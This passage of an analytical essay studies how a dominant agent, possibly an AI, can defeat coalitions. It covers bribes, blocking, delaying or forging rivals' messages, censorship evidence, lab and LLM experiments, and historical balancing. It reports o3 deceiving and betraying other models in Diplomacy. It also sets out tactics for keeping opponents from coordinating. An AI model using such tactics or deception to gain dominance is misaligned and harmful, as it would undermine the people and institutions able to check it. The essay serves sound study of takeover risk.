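If the rivals had 35 and 20 units instead, the strongest agent could give the larger rival 15 units in advance and still attack the weakest with 30 against 20. After the victory, the two would have 50 units each. The bribe would work, but the strongest agent would have given up its chance of hegemony to make the bribe credible.

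Rivals may accept less if they are short-sighted, if they underestimate how strong the dominant agent will be after its first victory, or if the outcome of a fight is uncertain. In Polborn and Polborn's model, where the outcome is uncertain, the agent with 30 units needs no payment to stay out of an attack on the weakest agent when m is 2.

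## Can control of communication keep rivals apart?

Bribes and threats change what a rival can gain or lose by resisting. A dominant agent can instead change what its rivals know about each other. Rivals who would all be better off resisting may still do nothing if each doubts that the others will join in.

A dominant agent may be able to block or read its rivals' messages, or deal with each rival in private while the rivals cannot talk to each other. It may also be more persuasive than they are.

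### Resisting only if others do

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) describes a coordination problem as a situation in which each person wants to join a collective action only if others do. Protests are an example, because a large crowd is more likely to succeed and its members are less likely to be arrested.

Suppose a dominant agent has 34 units, three rivals have 22 each, and the stronger side always wins. Any two rivals have 44 units together and can beat the dominant agent, but one alone will lose. In *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks* (Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues, 2018), an agent facing this kind of choice gets 0 if it stays out, gets 1 if it resists and enough others do too, and loses z if it resists and too few others do.

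Let P be the probability, in one rival's eyes, that at least one of the other two will resist. Resisting is worthwhile if

P − z × (1 − P) ≥ 0, or P ≥ z / (1 + z)

If the rival thinks that each of the others will resist with probability q, independently of the other, then P is 1 − (1 − q)², and the condition becomes

q ≥ 1 − 1/√(1 + z)

If rivals would lose as much from failure as they would gain from success (z = 1), q must be at least 0.29. It must be at least 0.50 if they would lose three times as much as they would gain, and at least 0.67 if they would lose eight times as much. Rivals therefore need more confidence when punishment is harsh, and control of communication reduces their confidence.

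The rivals may all resist or all stay out, depending on what each expects the others to do, so their power does not determine the outcome. Buyers who all receive the same exclusive offer are in a similar position.

These payoffs leave out free-riding, because a rival that stays out gains nothing from the others' victory. If it shared in the benefits anyway, its resistance would matter only if at least one of the other two did not resist. It would then resist only if q were at least z / (2 + z), which is 0.60 instead of 0.50 when z is 3.

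### Blocked, late and forged messages

If z is 3, a rival will call on the others to resist only if it has at least a 0.75 chance of finding a partner. Suppose there are two others, and each has a 60 percent chance of answering a call that arrives. The caller then has a 0.84 chance of finding a partner, so it makes the call. If the dominant agent blocks a quarter of all messages, that chance falls to 0.70 and the rival stays quiet. Blocking any share above a sixth is enough to prevent the call. Delaying the same share until after the fight works equally well.

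A dominant agent can also make its rivals' messages less believable by forging some. Suppose 40 percent of rivals are willing to resist, and only willing rivals say so. If the dominant agent forges this message from half of the unwilling ones, only 57 percent of the messages are genuine. A rival that has heard from just one of the others will no longer act, but a rival that has heard from both will still resist, because there is a 0.82 chance that at least one message is genuine.

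Rivals can ask each other to confirm messages, but confirmations can also get lost. If each message arrives with probability 0.9 and two rivals act only after four messages in a row arrive, they act 66 percent of the time.

Rivals can also show that they are willing to act by doing something that is hard to fake. Barberà and Jackson (2016), in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, find that mass protests can be an essential first step in a revolt because they show how many people are willing to take a risk, which easier forms of communication, such as social media, may not. They also find that people may revolt when they know very little or a great deal about each other, but that knowing whether a few others are willing can make staying at home the only equilibrium. A dominant agent might therefore do better to leave its rivals partly informed than to cut them off completely.

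### Why public messages do more than private ones

Chwe gives the example of two co-workers who get separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement calls to them to come for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. Both may hear the call and still stay on, because neither knows whether the other heard it. Even if one sees the other look up, the other may not know they were seen. If they make eye contact, the doubts disappear and they get off.

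The friend's call is then common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows about it, and so on without end. An email that lists its recipients comes close to creating common knowledge, but the same email sent by blind copy does not, because each recipient is unsure who else received it.

This gives a dominant agent a reason to avoid public provocations. In 1977, Egyptian president Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread, which had been constant for many years, and major riots followed. The government later made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Chwe points out that people could notice their own bread had changed without knowing how many others had noticed.

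In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe describes a radio soap opera that seemed to influence people only when they knew others had heard it, such as when a village heard it over a loudspeaker or at community meetings.

Nobody can consciously think through endless layers of knowledge, and fewer may be enough for people to coordinate. Korkmaz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people coordinated most often when they had common knowledge, but also a series of six experiments in which, under some conditions, two layers of knowledge led to more coordination than common knowledge did.

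### Which links matter most

Cutting a few links between rivals can sometimes prevent a coalition as effectively as silencing all of them. Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, studies people who use a network to tell their neighbours how many participants they need before they will join in. The network informs later participants about earlier ones and creates common knowledge among those who act at the same stage. In an earlier version of the theory, Chwe's "cliques", groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, create the common knowledge needed for collective action.

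Suppose there are four rivals, A to D, and each will resist only if it is certain that at least three will do so. If their links form a square, each hears from two neighbours and knows that three rivals, including itself, are willing. But nobody acts, because A, for example, knows that B is willing but has no link to C, on the opposite corner, and so cannot be sure that B has found enough partners. If the four links instead join A, B and C in a triangle, with D linked only to C, the three in the triangle can act together.

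A stronger dominant agent needs to cut fewer communication links between its rivals, because more of them must join together to beat it. An agent with 34 units facing three rivals with 22 each must cut all three links between them, because any two rivals that can still communicate can beat it. An agent with 46 units facing three rivals with 18 each can be beaten only by all three together, so cutting one link is enough.

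Korkmaz and colleagues tested the theory online with 165 people, each grouped with four computer players that followed the theory's predictions. People earned 50 units for staying out. For participating, they earned 150 if enough others joined in and nothing otherwise, so participating was worthwhile on average if the chance of success was above one third. People generally participated more than the theory predicted. Messages brought their choices closer to the predictions, which sometimes meant participating less. The experiment shows how individuals respond to a network, but not whether a group of people would succeed in using one.

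### What Chinese censors delete

China's censorship of social media is large-scale evidence of which messages a powerful government wants to block. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and then checked repeatedly whether the posts were still online. Censors deleted about 13 percent of them, mostly within a day.

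King and colleagues identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and the event behind each. For each topic, they compared the share of posts that censors deleted during the burst with the share deleted at other times. For events that might lead to collective action, such as protests, the share was 27 percentage points higher during bursts. For government policies it was one point lower, and for other news four points lower.

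During events that might lead to collective action, censors deleted posts whether they supported or criticized the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation led to a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but censors deleted many of the posts about it. On a local website in Wenzhou, they removed all posts supporting an environmental activist whom the central government also supported. King and colleagues think this was probably because the activist had a record of organizing people. Censors generally tolerated criticism, except when it was directed at them.

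These results are evidence of what the censors wanted to prevent, but they do not show how much collective action the deletions prevented. The data also exclude posts that people were afraid to write and posts that automatic filters blocked before publication.

Researchers disagree about the censors' motives. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, contrasts King and colleagues' explanation with the view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations overlap, because such news may also show unhappy citizens how many others are unhappy.

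### How often people resist together

Economists have measured the effect of messages more directly in laboratory games. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested Weingast's model of a ruler who harms one group and shares some of the gain with another. Each game had a leader and two responders, and 522 people took part.

If the leader left both responders alone, it earned 6 and they earned 8 each. If it exploited one and shared the gain with the other, the leader earned 8, the victim 2 and the favoured responder 9. Each responder could then challenge the leader at a cost of 1. If both did, the leader earned nothing and they earned 7 each, but a single challenge had no effect.

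This is harder than a pure coordination problem because the favoured responder earns 9 by keeping quiet and only 7 by helping the victim. In a single encounter, a favoured responder who cares only about money will not help, whatever the responders tell each other. In a repeated game, patient responders may have a reason to defend each other, as in Weingast's model.

In half of the versions in the table, responders could, before deciding, tell each other whether they intended to challenge. These messages were not binding, and the leader could not see them. Joint resistance is the share of attempts to divide the responders that both of them challenged. All figures leave out the first 20 periods.

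| Who played together | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages | Leader exploits someone, no messages | Leader exploits someone, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every period | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for 8 periods | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Same group, 7/8 chance of continuing | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| Same group for 50 periods | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

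Messages helped the responders in every version, but most attempts to divide them still succeeded. When responders could exchange messages and stayed in the same group for 50 periods, joint resistance ranged from zero to 89 percent across sessions.

The favoured responder's message mattered most. When both responders said they would challenge, both did so 48 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the version. When only the victim said so, both challenged at most 4 percent of the time. A dominant agent that can block only some messages may therefore gain most by blocking those from the rivals it treats well.

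What rivals can say also matters. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when responders could write freely instead of only stating their intentions. The increase came mainly from being able to write freely, and less from having several chances to send a message.

Real contestants are often organizations, but this may not change the result much. Cason and Mui found the same rates of resistance and exploitation when each player was a group as when each was an individual, and messages again helped deter the leader.

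Messages can be even more useful when nobody gains from the leader's favour. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, report that players who would all do best by cooperating often fail to do so without communication, but regularly succeed when everyone must first send a free message.

### Reading rivals' messages

A dominant agent that can read its rivals' messages may do better to let them through, because it can learn from them whom to attack. In the three-rival example with z = 3, a caller with a 0.84 chance of finding a partner can expect to gain 0.36. If the dominant agent intercepts the call and attacks before help arrives, the caller loses 3. The caller will therefore stay silent if the chance of interception is above about 11 percent.

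Leaders in the laboratory singled out those who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at eight-period games in which the leader exploited someone in at least six periods. In nine of these games, only the favoured responder challenged in the first period, and in eight of those nine the leader made that responder the next victim. In one-shot games where leaders could see the responders' messages, leaders used the messages to choose a victim, and responders changed what they wrote.

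Rivals can respond by hiding who they are. In another version of the eight-period game, the responders could not send messages, but the experimenters shuffled their labels every period so that the leader could not tell who had resisted before. Joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent, more than it did with private messages alone. Cason and Mui suggest that leaders, in turn, have a reason to make communication visible, and mention China's requirement that microblog users register under their real names.

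However, secrecy makes it harder for rivals to coordinate. A public call to resist creates common knowledge but also warns the dominant agent. Secret messages are safer, but they leave each recipient less sure who else will act. Rivals can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing publicly on a signal while they are still safe, and using secret channels only for details.

### Dealing with each rival separately

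A dominant agent may also be the only one that can talk to everybody. *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures* (Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya, 2019) studies coalitions among agents with limited contact. An offer that has to pass through other agents probably won't arrive if it would hurt any of them. In one version, the agents stand in a line and a coalition must be an unbroken row of neighbors. With ten agents, this allows 55 of the 1,023 possible coalitions.

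Caskurlu and colleagues apply these limits to agents who choose among shared resources, and their games have no dominant agent. But the same limits have a large effect when agents with 45, 30 and 25 units divide a prize of 100 by majority. If the two weaker agents are linked only through the strongest, they cannot form a coalition without it, although it can form one with either of them.

If the strongest agent keeps 90 and gives 10 to the agent with 30, the agent with 25 gets nothing. That agent will therefore accept 5, which lets the strongest keep 95. The agent with 30 can then offer to accept less than 5. The only division that no available coalition can block gives the strongest agent everything, so the core is no longer empty. In this game, controlling the only channel gets the strongest agent as much as predominance would.

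One direct link between the two weaker agents would end this advantage. They could again form a majority without the strongest agent, leaving the core empty as before. A dominant agent that relies on private dealings therefore has to prevent even occasional contact between its rivals.

### Persuading rivals that nobody will resist

A persuasive agent can deter its rivals from resisting by convincing each of them that the others will not resist, even if none of them believes it deserves to rule. Chwe quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that people may all obey a ruler "by the mere supposition of the others' continued obedience".

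The dominant agent can stop a coalition by persuading just one rival to stay out, if the others hear of it. In the three-rival example with z at 3, suppose each rival thinks that each of the others will resist with probability 0.60. Each then has a 0.84 chance of finding a partner, which is above the 0.75 they need, so all three resist. If the dominant agent persuades one to stay out and the other two hear of it, each has only one possible partner left. Their chance of finding a partner drops to 0.60, so they give up too. If they don't hear of it, they may still resist and win, so the dominant agent has a reason to publicize its success.

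People's beliefs about each other can be badly wrong even without such an effort. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 percent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 percent believed that most white people in their area did. Many people in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe were dissatisfied with their governments, but few knew how many others were too. Some scholars think that modern communication technology and more contact with foreigners helped people find out, and that this contributed to the collapse of those governments.

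## What happens when people or AI agents play these games?

Many of the models assume that agents can foresee who will turn on them after a victory, but people in laboratory games often fail to. Weaker players tend to combine against the strongest, but many choose a partner who then takes everything. There are fewer experiments with AI agents, and their results depend heavily on the instructions the agents receive.

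### Groups of three

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow predicted which pairs would form in groups of three whose members differ in strength. He assumed that everyone wants to control as many others as possible, and that the stronger member of a pair controls the weaker. Suppose three agents have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. The agent with 3 prefers to join the agent with 2, because it would control its partner and the pair would control the strongest agent. The agent with 2 would be the junior partner in any pair, so it might join either of the others. Caplow therefore predicted that the two strongest would not pair up.

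The psychologists Vinacke and Arkoff tested this in 1957 with 90 male students, who played a board game in groups of three. Each player moved the number shown on a shared die throw multiplied by their own strength, so the strongest was certain to win unless the other two combined. Any two players could add their strengths once they agreed how to divide the prize.

When three players had strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players combined in about two thirds of the games. The weakest joined the strongest in about a fifth, and the two strongest combined in about a tenth. The strongest player therefore belonged to only about a third of the coalitions, compared with two thirds if all pairs had been equally likely. When one player was predominant, with 4 units against 2 and 1, a coalition was pointless, but players still formed one in about a third of the games.

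Any two of the players with 4, 3 and 2 units could beat the third, so strength should not have mattered so much. Kline examined these experiments in a thesis and wrote that researchers had found evidence of two patterns. In one, the two weaker players combine and divide the payoff in proportion to their strength. In the other, all three pairs are equally common and split the payoff evenly, as the stable set of the three-agent game would suggest.

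Kline suspected that the design of the experiments had produced both patterns. The first two players to agree won, which encouraged hasty deals, and the payoff was worth little to them. The strongest player also had higher status because it would win if nobody formed a coalition. But a dominant agent outside the laboratory often has the same advantage, so this feature may make the game more realistic.

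The rule for dividing the prize strongly affects which coalition forms. In one experiment, partners had to divide the prize in proportion to their strength, and the two weaker players combined in almost every game. Under this rule, each weaker player gets a larger share with the other than with the strongest player. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the middle player would get 60 percent with the weakest and 43 percent with the strongest, and the weakest would get 40 percent with the middle player and 33 percent with the strongest.

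People also choose partners differently when the stronger side can lose. De Young confirmed earlier findings that they pick weaker partners more often when the stronger side is certain to win. When the result depends partly on chance, they tend to look for the coalition with the most power. If m is 2, an agent with 25 units facing others with 45 and 30 has a reason to do this, because it wins the first fight with probability 0.84 alongside the strongest agent but only 0.60 alongside the other. Uncertainty may therefore lead weak agents to bandwagon, at least if they don't think about what their partner will do next.

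### A direct test of the ruling-coalition theory

In the board game, the game ended once a winning pair shared the prize, but in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory the winners can then expel each other. Economists tested this theory with 132 students at the University of Hawaii, in groups of three whose members held 20, 35 and 45 units of power. The players proposed coalitions and voted on them by majority, much as in the theory, and whoever remained at the end divided $5 in proportion to power. Each student played up to 15 games, with new partners and a new level of power each time.

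In theory, all three players should stay together, because the weaker member of any pair should refuse to form it. But in the first few games, more than half of the groups ended with one player taking everything. All three stayed together in about 30 percent of early games and 40 percent of later ones.

The weakest player often failed to protect itself. It accepted about half of the offers to form a pair, and about a third of its opening proposals were for a pair with the player who had 35 units. When the others let such a pair form, the stronger partner ended up alone 79 percent of the time.

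The stronger players took advantage of this. When the player with 35 units made the opening proposal, it suggested a pair with the weakest player 73 percent of the time. This earned it $2.84 on average, compared with $1.75 in a coalition of all three. In the early games, the strongest player could also expect to gain by proposing a pair with the weakest, earning $2.81. By the later games this had fallen to $2.28, barely more than its $2.25 share of a coalition of all three, because more of the weakest players had learned to refuse.

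Short-sighted rivals can therefore help or harm a dominant agent. The weakest agent may help it to hegemony by accepting its offer, or may help the middle agent remove it. In this experiment, the weakest players seemed to understand the danger of pairing with the strongest player, since they rarely proposed it, but many overlooked that the middle player could expel them just as easily.

Higher stakes may have made players more careful. In some sessions the last game was for $50, and all three players stayed together in 62 percent of those games, compared with 40 percent when the last game was for $5 or $20. With only 11 sessions, a comparison of whole sessions could not rule out chance, but the effect was clear in a regression on individual games.

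### Too strong to find a partner

In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) tested whether extra power can hurt an agent, as it sometimes does in the theory. They put 240 people at Wuhan University in groups of four, where one player had either 7 or 9 votes and the other three had 4 each. A coalition with more than half of the votes won a prize. In both cases, the strong player needed only one partner to win, while the weak players could win without the strong player only if all three combined.

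In some versions of the game, players made a binding agreement on the coalition and the division of the prize at the same time. In others, they formed a coalition first and then voted on how to divide the prize, and a division needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes to pass. In a coalition with one weak player, a strong player with 7 votes has 64 percent of the votes, so it needs its partner's consent. With 9 votes it has 69 percent, so it can take the whole prize without that consent.

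| Strong player's votes | When players divided the prize | Strong player in the winning coalition | Strong player's average share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | In advance, binding | 86% | 57% |
| 9 | In advance, binding | 95% | 64% |
| 7 | Afterwards | 93% | 47% |
| 9 | Afterwards | 49% | 32% |
| 7 | Afterwards, with messages | 91% | 56% |
| 9 | Afterwards, with messages | 40% | 26% |

Two more votes made no significant difference to the strong player when agreements were binding. When agreements were not binding, the extra votes cut its chance of being in the winning coalition almost in half, and the most common coalition was the three weak players together.

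A strong player with 9 votes who could not make binding promises still found partners about half of the time, although Ke and colleagues had expected the weak players always to unite against it. The partners had some reason to join, since only 43 percent of the strong players in such pairs offered their partner nothing. Weak players who joined the strong one received 26 percent of the prize on average, not far below the 33 percent they got in a coalition of three weak players.

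Messages did not help the strong player win trust. Players could tell each other how they intended to divide the prize, but most strong players who named a division asked for more once the coalition had formed. Those with 9 votes asked for 49 percent on average in their messages and 70 percent afterwards. In the experiments on collective resistance, by contrast, non-binding messages helped weaker players coordinate. Talk seems more useful to rivals who want to act together than to a strong player who will later have a reason to break its word.

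When the strong player had 7 votes, messages helped it because the weak players used them to compete to join it, promising to accept less. The average share of a weak player who joined it fell from 49 to 38 percent. So a moderately strong agent may gain from letting its rivals make offers, as long as they aren't afraid to join it.

### Who joins an alliance?

In these voting games, players can use their power without spending anything. When fighting takes effort, strongly motivated players prefer to stand alone, probably because partners would free-ride on them. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, found this preference in an experiment with 231 people in Munich. Three players competed for 450 tokens, with m equal to 1, and two of them could vote to form an alliance against the third. If they disagreed, chance decided. All three players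 had the same means, so none was dominant.

An alliance should have been worth as much to the two players as fighting separately, so the experimenters added a fee of five tokens to one of the options. The alliance still got 49 percent of the votes when it carried the fee, compared with 63 percent when the fee was on fighting separately.

Allies made much more effort than theory predicts. Free-riding should have limited them to winning a third of the time, but they won almost half of the time. Members of alliances the experimenters imposed spent 52 tokens each, and members of alliances formed by a vote spent 63. People who had voted against an alliance but ended up in one anyway spent the most, 87 tokens on average, perhaps because they expected little from a partner who had been keen to join.

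Players in chosen alliances put in more effort but won hardly more often, because the outsider also fought harder. Free-riding among its rivals may therefore protect a dominant agent less than theory suggests. But its most determined rivals may also be the least willing to join a coalition.

### After the victory

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) found that once an alliance had won, its members fought each other over the prize even harder than strangers did. Members also expected this fight, so they put less effort into fighting the common enemy.

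An early draft of the same paper reached different conclusions. In that version, Ke and colleagues reported on 240 students, some of whom competed in pairs against a single player for 450 tokens. In theory, two allies should spend a total of 50 tokens if they will split the prize equally, but only 18 if they will have to fight over it. In the second half of the experiment, they spent about 148 and 134 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Allies who then fought each other spent about as much as strangers did.

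The two versions reach different conclusions about whether the prospect of a later fight weakens an alliance, but neither reports that allies went easier on each other because they had won together. In the draft, players fought harder in the early rounds against partners who had made a large effort for the alliance. They may have taken that effort as a sign of how hard the partner would fight next.

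These allies had no choice about whether to fight over the prize. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) let the winning allies choose between a fixed split and a fight. With an equal split, each ally gets 225 tokens. A fight is worth only about 113 on average after the cost of effort, so players who care only about money should never choose to fight.

Fights between allies were more likely when the split was unequal, even though the disadvantaged player could expect to lose money by fighting. They were also more likely, and fiercer, when one ally had done more than the other against the common enemy. Players who expected a fight over an unequal split made less effort for the alliance. Non-binding declarations of peace made before the contest did not help.

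This suggests that a dominant agent could divide a coalition without bribes by directing most of its force at one member. The burden would then fall unevenly, giving the allies more to quarrel about. But the quarrel might come too late to save the agent unless its rivals expect it and hold back.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Early research on AI agents found that they had trouble forming alliances at all. Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. In one game, three players each start with chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of its own chips to another player or throws it away, and the player with the most chips at the end wins.

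If all three players throw their chips away, they tie and each gets a third of the prize. Two players who give each other their chips get half each. But a player who accepts chips and gives none in return wins alone, so each ally is tempted to cheat. Agents that learned independently formed alliances only when they could make contracts that bound both sides. Coalitions in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory also depend on whether partners can bind themselves.

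Cicero, a system that Meta presented in 2022, did well at the board game Diplomacy without binding contracts. In the game, seven powers compete for control of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Players negotiate in private and can break any promise. Cicero combined a language model, which wrote its messages, with a planning program that predicted what the other players would do. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

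Cicero's success shows that an AI system can build useful alliances by talking. It is weaker evidence about dominant agents, because Cicero began each game as one of seven powers of roughly similar strength. Its human opponents also did not know they were playing against an AI, so they had no special reason to unite against it.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems*, looked at how a faster learner affects a slower one. They measured power as how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals:

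POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the position, γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the immediate reward for being there, and V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get from there. Suppose each place on a map has a random value between 0 and 1, and an agent can move to a place and stay there. The agent's POWER is 0.5 if it can reach one place, 0.75 if it can reach three, and 0.9 if it can reach nine, because the best of several places is likely to have a high value.

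This measure captures an agent's options but does not directly show whether the agent would win a fight. Two agents' POWER also cannot simply be added, because both agents may depend on access to the same places.

Harris and Suo simulated two agents on a small grid. One learned so much faster that it could treat the other's behaviour as fixed and find the best response to it. When the two agents' goals were unrelated, positions that gave the faster agent more POWER tended to give the slower one less. A slow agent may therefore have a reason to resist a fast one, even if the fast one has no wish to harm it. The simulations had only two agents, so they don't show whether several slow ones could combine.

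### Language models as players

Language models can negotiate without special training, so it is easy to have them play against each other. *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (Duffy, 2025) describes a game in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning and OpenAI's o3 secretly organized a coalition to stop it. o3 won over Gemini's ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. After the coalition stopped Gemini, o3 betrayed Claude and won the game.

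The leader lost this game because a weaker player trusted a partner it should have feared. Many of the students with 20 units made the same mistake. If Claude had foreseen the betrayal, it might have stayed with Gemini, although Gemini could also have turned on it. The game shows that language models can form a coalition against a leader without binding agreements, but a single game cannot show how often they do.

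How reliably LLM agents settle into groups depends on the prompt. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have long surpassed. The agents had different skills, and each chose which group to join. A group's value depended on the best skill among its members in each area, minus a coordination penalty that grew with the group's size. Members shared this value equally.

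An outcome counted as stable if no single agent preferred to move to another group or work alone. With an ordinary prompt, 42 percent of outcomes were stable. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 58 percent, and a prompt that guided them through comparing possible coalitions raised it to 73 percent.

Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends more on consistency than on good judgement. An agent that always prefers the wrong group will stay in it, while one that changes its answer each time keeps disrupting the groups. In the simplest case, their lower bound on the chance of a stable outcome is pᴷ, where K is the number of close decisions and p is the chance that an agent answers each one consistently. With ten close decisions, the bound is 0.90 if p is 0.99, but 0.60 if p is 0.95. A dominant agent could therefore find it much easier to keep its rivals apart if they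 are slightly inconsistent.

However, a stable outcome can be one in which no coalition forms. In one of the paper's examples, two agents who work together get 0.10 each, and three get 0.02 each. By the same formula, each of the three would get at least 0.30 alone, so the stable outcome is for all three to stay alone. The games also have no dominant agent and no way to take resources from outsiders. They test whether models can settle into groups, which is only part of what rivals need to do.

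Prompts also affect how agents bid in contests. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for parts of a resource. Each agent received a fraction equal to its share of the total bids, which is Tullock's formula with m equal to 1. When the researchers prompted the agents to maximize their immediate profit, they bid about as much as theory predicts. When the researchers instead told them to think about all ten rounds, explained that everyone would gain from lower bids and suggested how to signal cooperation, the agents bid less and came close to the best joint outcome.

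In an example with two agents and a resource worth 2 to each, the theoretical bid is 0.5, which leaves each with a profit of 0.5. One agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The first got only a third of the resource but earned 0.57, more than before, and decided to keep its bid low in the hope that the other would follow.

This cooperation was fragile. Yao and colleagues found that agents gave less weight to the others' profits as the last round approached, and almost none after another agent had raised its bid. Larger groups reached the best joint outcome only if the agents could see what each of the others did. Agents that saw only the total couldn't tell who was cooperating. A dominant agent's rivals may face a similar difficulty if they can't see how much each one contributes.

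### From short games to lasting control

The bidding game allows a rough comparison between people and AI agents, because students in the *Brothers in arms* draft played a contest with the same formula. Theory predicts that two players will together spend half the prize's value. Two students who had never been allies spent about 75 percent, while the two Gemini agents spent 15 percent after cutting their bids. Much of this difference probably comes from the prompt, which came close to telling the agents to cooperate. People also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake, which instructions can't remove.

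AI agents may therefore fight less wastefully than people over the spoils of a joint victory, if whoever instructs them wants that. But because their behavior depends on their instructions, it is hard to predict what they would do in a real contest. A study of one model under one prompt is weak evidence of how another model would behave, or how the same model would behave if its owner told it to win at any cost.

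Games with people are limited in a different way, because the players have little to lose. A student who lost everything in the Hawaii experiment usually missed out on a share of $5, and could play again a few minutes later. The results with $50 suggest that people think harder about their partners when more is at stake. Leaders who could lose their country or their lives might be even more careful.

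On the other hand, the students could practise, and fewer of the weakest players joined a dangerous partner in the later games than in the early ones. A contest for control of everything may happen only once, with no chance to learn from misjudging a partner. The early games, in which one player usually ended up with everything, may therefore be the better guide. Political leaders do gain experience from smaller struggles, but those may not show how a rival will behave when it is first strong enough to take over.

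The experiments also leave out much of what could make a dominant agent dangerous. Players know exactly how strong everyone is, and nobody can build up power in secret or strike before the others can respond. The experiments are therefore better evidence about mistrust between allies than about secret buildups or fast attacks. Even on mistrust, the direction of an effect is probably more reliable than its size. For example, the finding that extra votes hurt a player who cannot make binding promises may well hold elsewhere, but the 49 percent chance of finding a partner depends on a rule that lets a player with just over two thirds of a coalition's votes take the whole prize.

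Language models could help fill some of these gaps, because researchers can run long games with them thousands of times at little cost. They could start three agents with 45, 30 and 25 units, let power grow or stay hidden, and see how often the leader reaches hegemony. They would also have to vary the models and prompts, since a result that holds for only one combination of model and prompt might disappear when the next model is released.

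## Have coalitions stopped dominant agents in history and in nature?

Waltz thought that thousands of years of states fighting for survival showed that they always balance against a power that comes close to hegemony. But scholars took most of their evidence from modern Europe. After the Cold War, when few states tried to balance against the United States, scholars began to study earlier periods in which one power had dominated (Oxford University Press, 2019).

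### How often one state came to dominate

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) is the broadest of these studies. Its eight cases include Assyria's expansion in the Middle East, Greek resistance to Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas, and East Asia under Chinese leadership.

Kaufman and colleagues say that one state has hegemony over another if it effectively controls the other's foreign policy. They call a system of states hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. The dominant state need not control the entire system, since even Rome at its height did not control the neighbouring Parthian Empire.

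Under a stricter definition, a state balances only if it acts to stop the leading state from becoming a hegemon, by forming an alliance, building up its own forces or copying the leading state's methods. This definition counts a state as bandwagoning if it sides with the leading state against a local rival, even if the rival is the more immediate danger.

In case after case, one state came to dominate. Kaufman and colleagues also counted decades in a larger set of historical data, and found that balanced and unbalanced distributions of power were about equally common. This is strong evidence against Waltz's rule, but it does not mean a dominant state has an even chance of success. A single victory may create an empire that lasts three centuries, which adds 30 unbalanced decades to the count.

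The book gives several reasons why balancing might fail. States far from the threat can leave the fighting to its neighbours. States may also be unsure which power is the most dangerous, and if they combine against an old hegemon, they may allow a new one to rise.

Much also depends on whether conquest makes the conqueror stronger. Many of the models assume it does, but an empire that cannot govern and tax the land it seizes may gain little. Kaufman and colleagues therefore expect hegemony to be more likely where rulers have better methods of administration.

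An expanding empire may also meet new opponents, because the peoples it reaches who were previously outside the contest have a reason to form states to resist it. In modern Europe, Russia and later the United States entered the contest from the edges and helped stop states at the centre from dominating. Most of the models exclude this possibility because they start with a fixed number of agents.

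### Land powers and sea powers

Coalitions have a better record in Europe. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) examines the great powers' alliances over the last five centuries. These powers often allied against the leading state in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power in the wider world.

Even in Europe, the leader had to be very strong before other states opposed it. Levy and Thompson (2007) report in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that the great powers systematically opposed land powers that approached hegemony, but not weaker leaders. In earlier work on Europe since 1495, they estimated that this opposition began when the leader held about a third of the great powers' combined military strength.

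One third is well below the half of all power at which states resist in the survival models. Resisting this early makes sense if fights are uncertain. When m is 2, a state with a third of all power has a 0.20 chance of beating the rest combined, and a 0.50 chance if they wait until it has half.

Levy and Thompson found the reverse pattern at sea. When the leading sea power was stronger, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against it, and more and larger alliances formed with it. Their explanation is that sea powers mainly want access to markets, not the territory of other great powers. A dominant agent may therefore provoke less opposition if it does not want to take what its rivals most need to keep.

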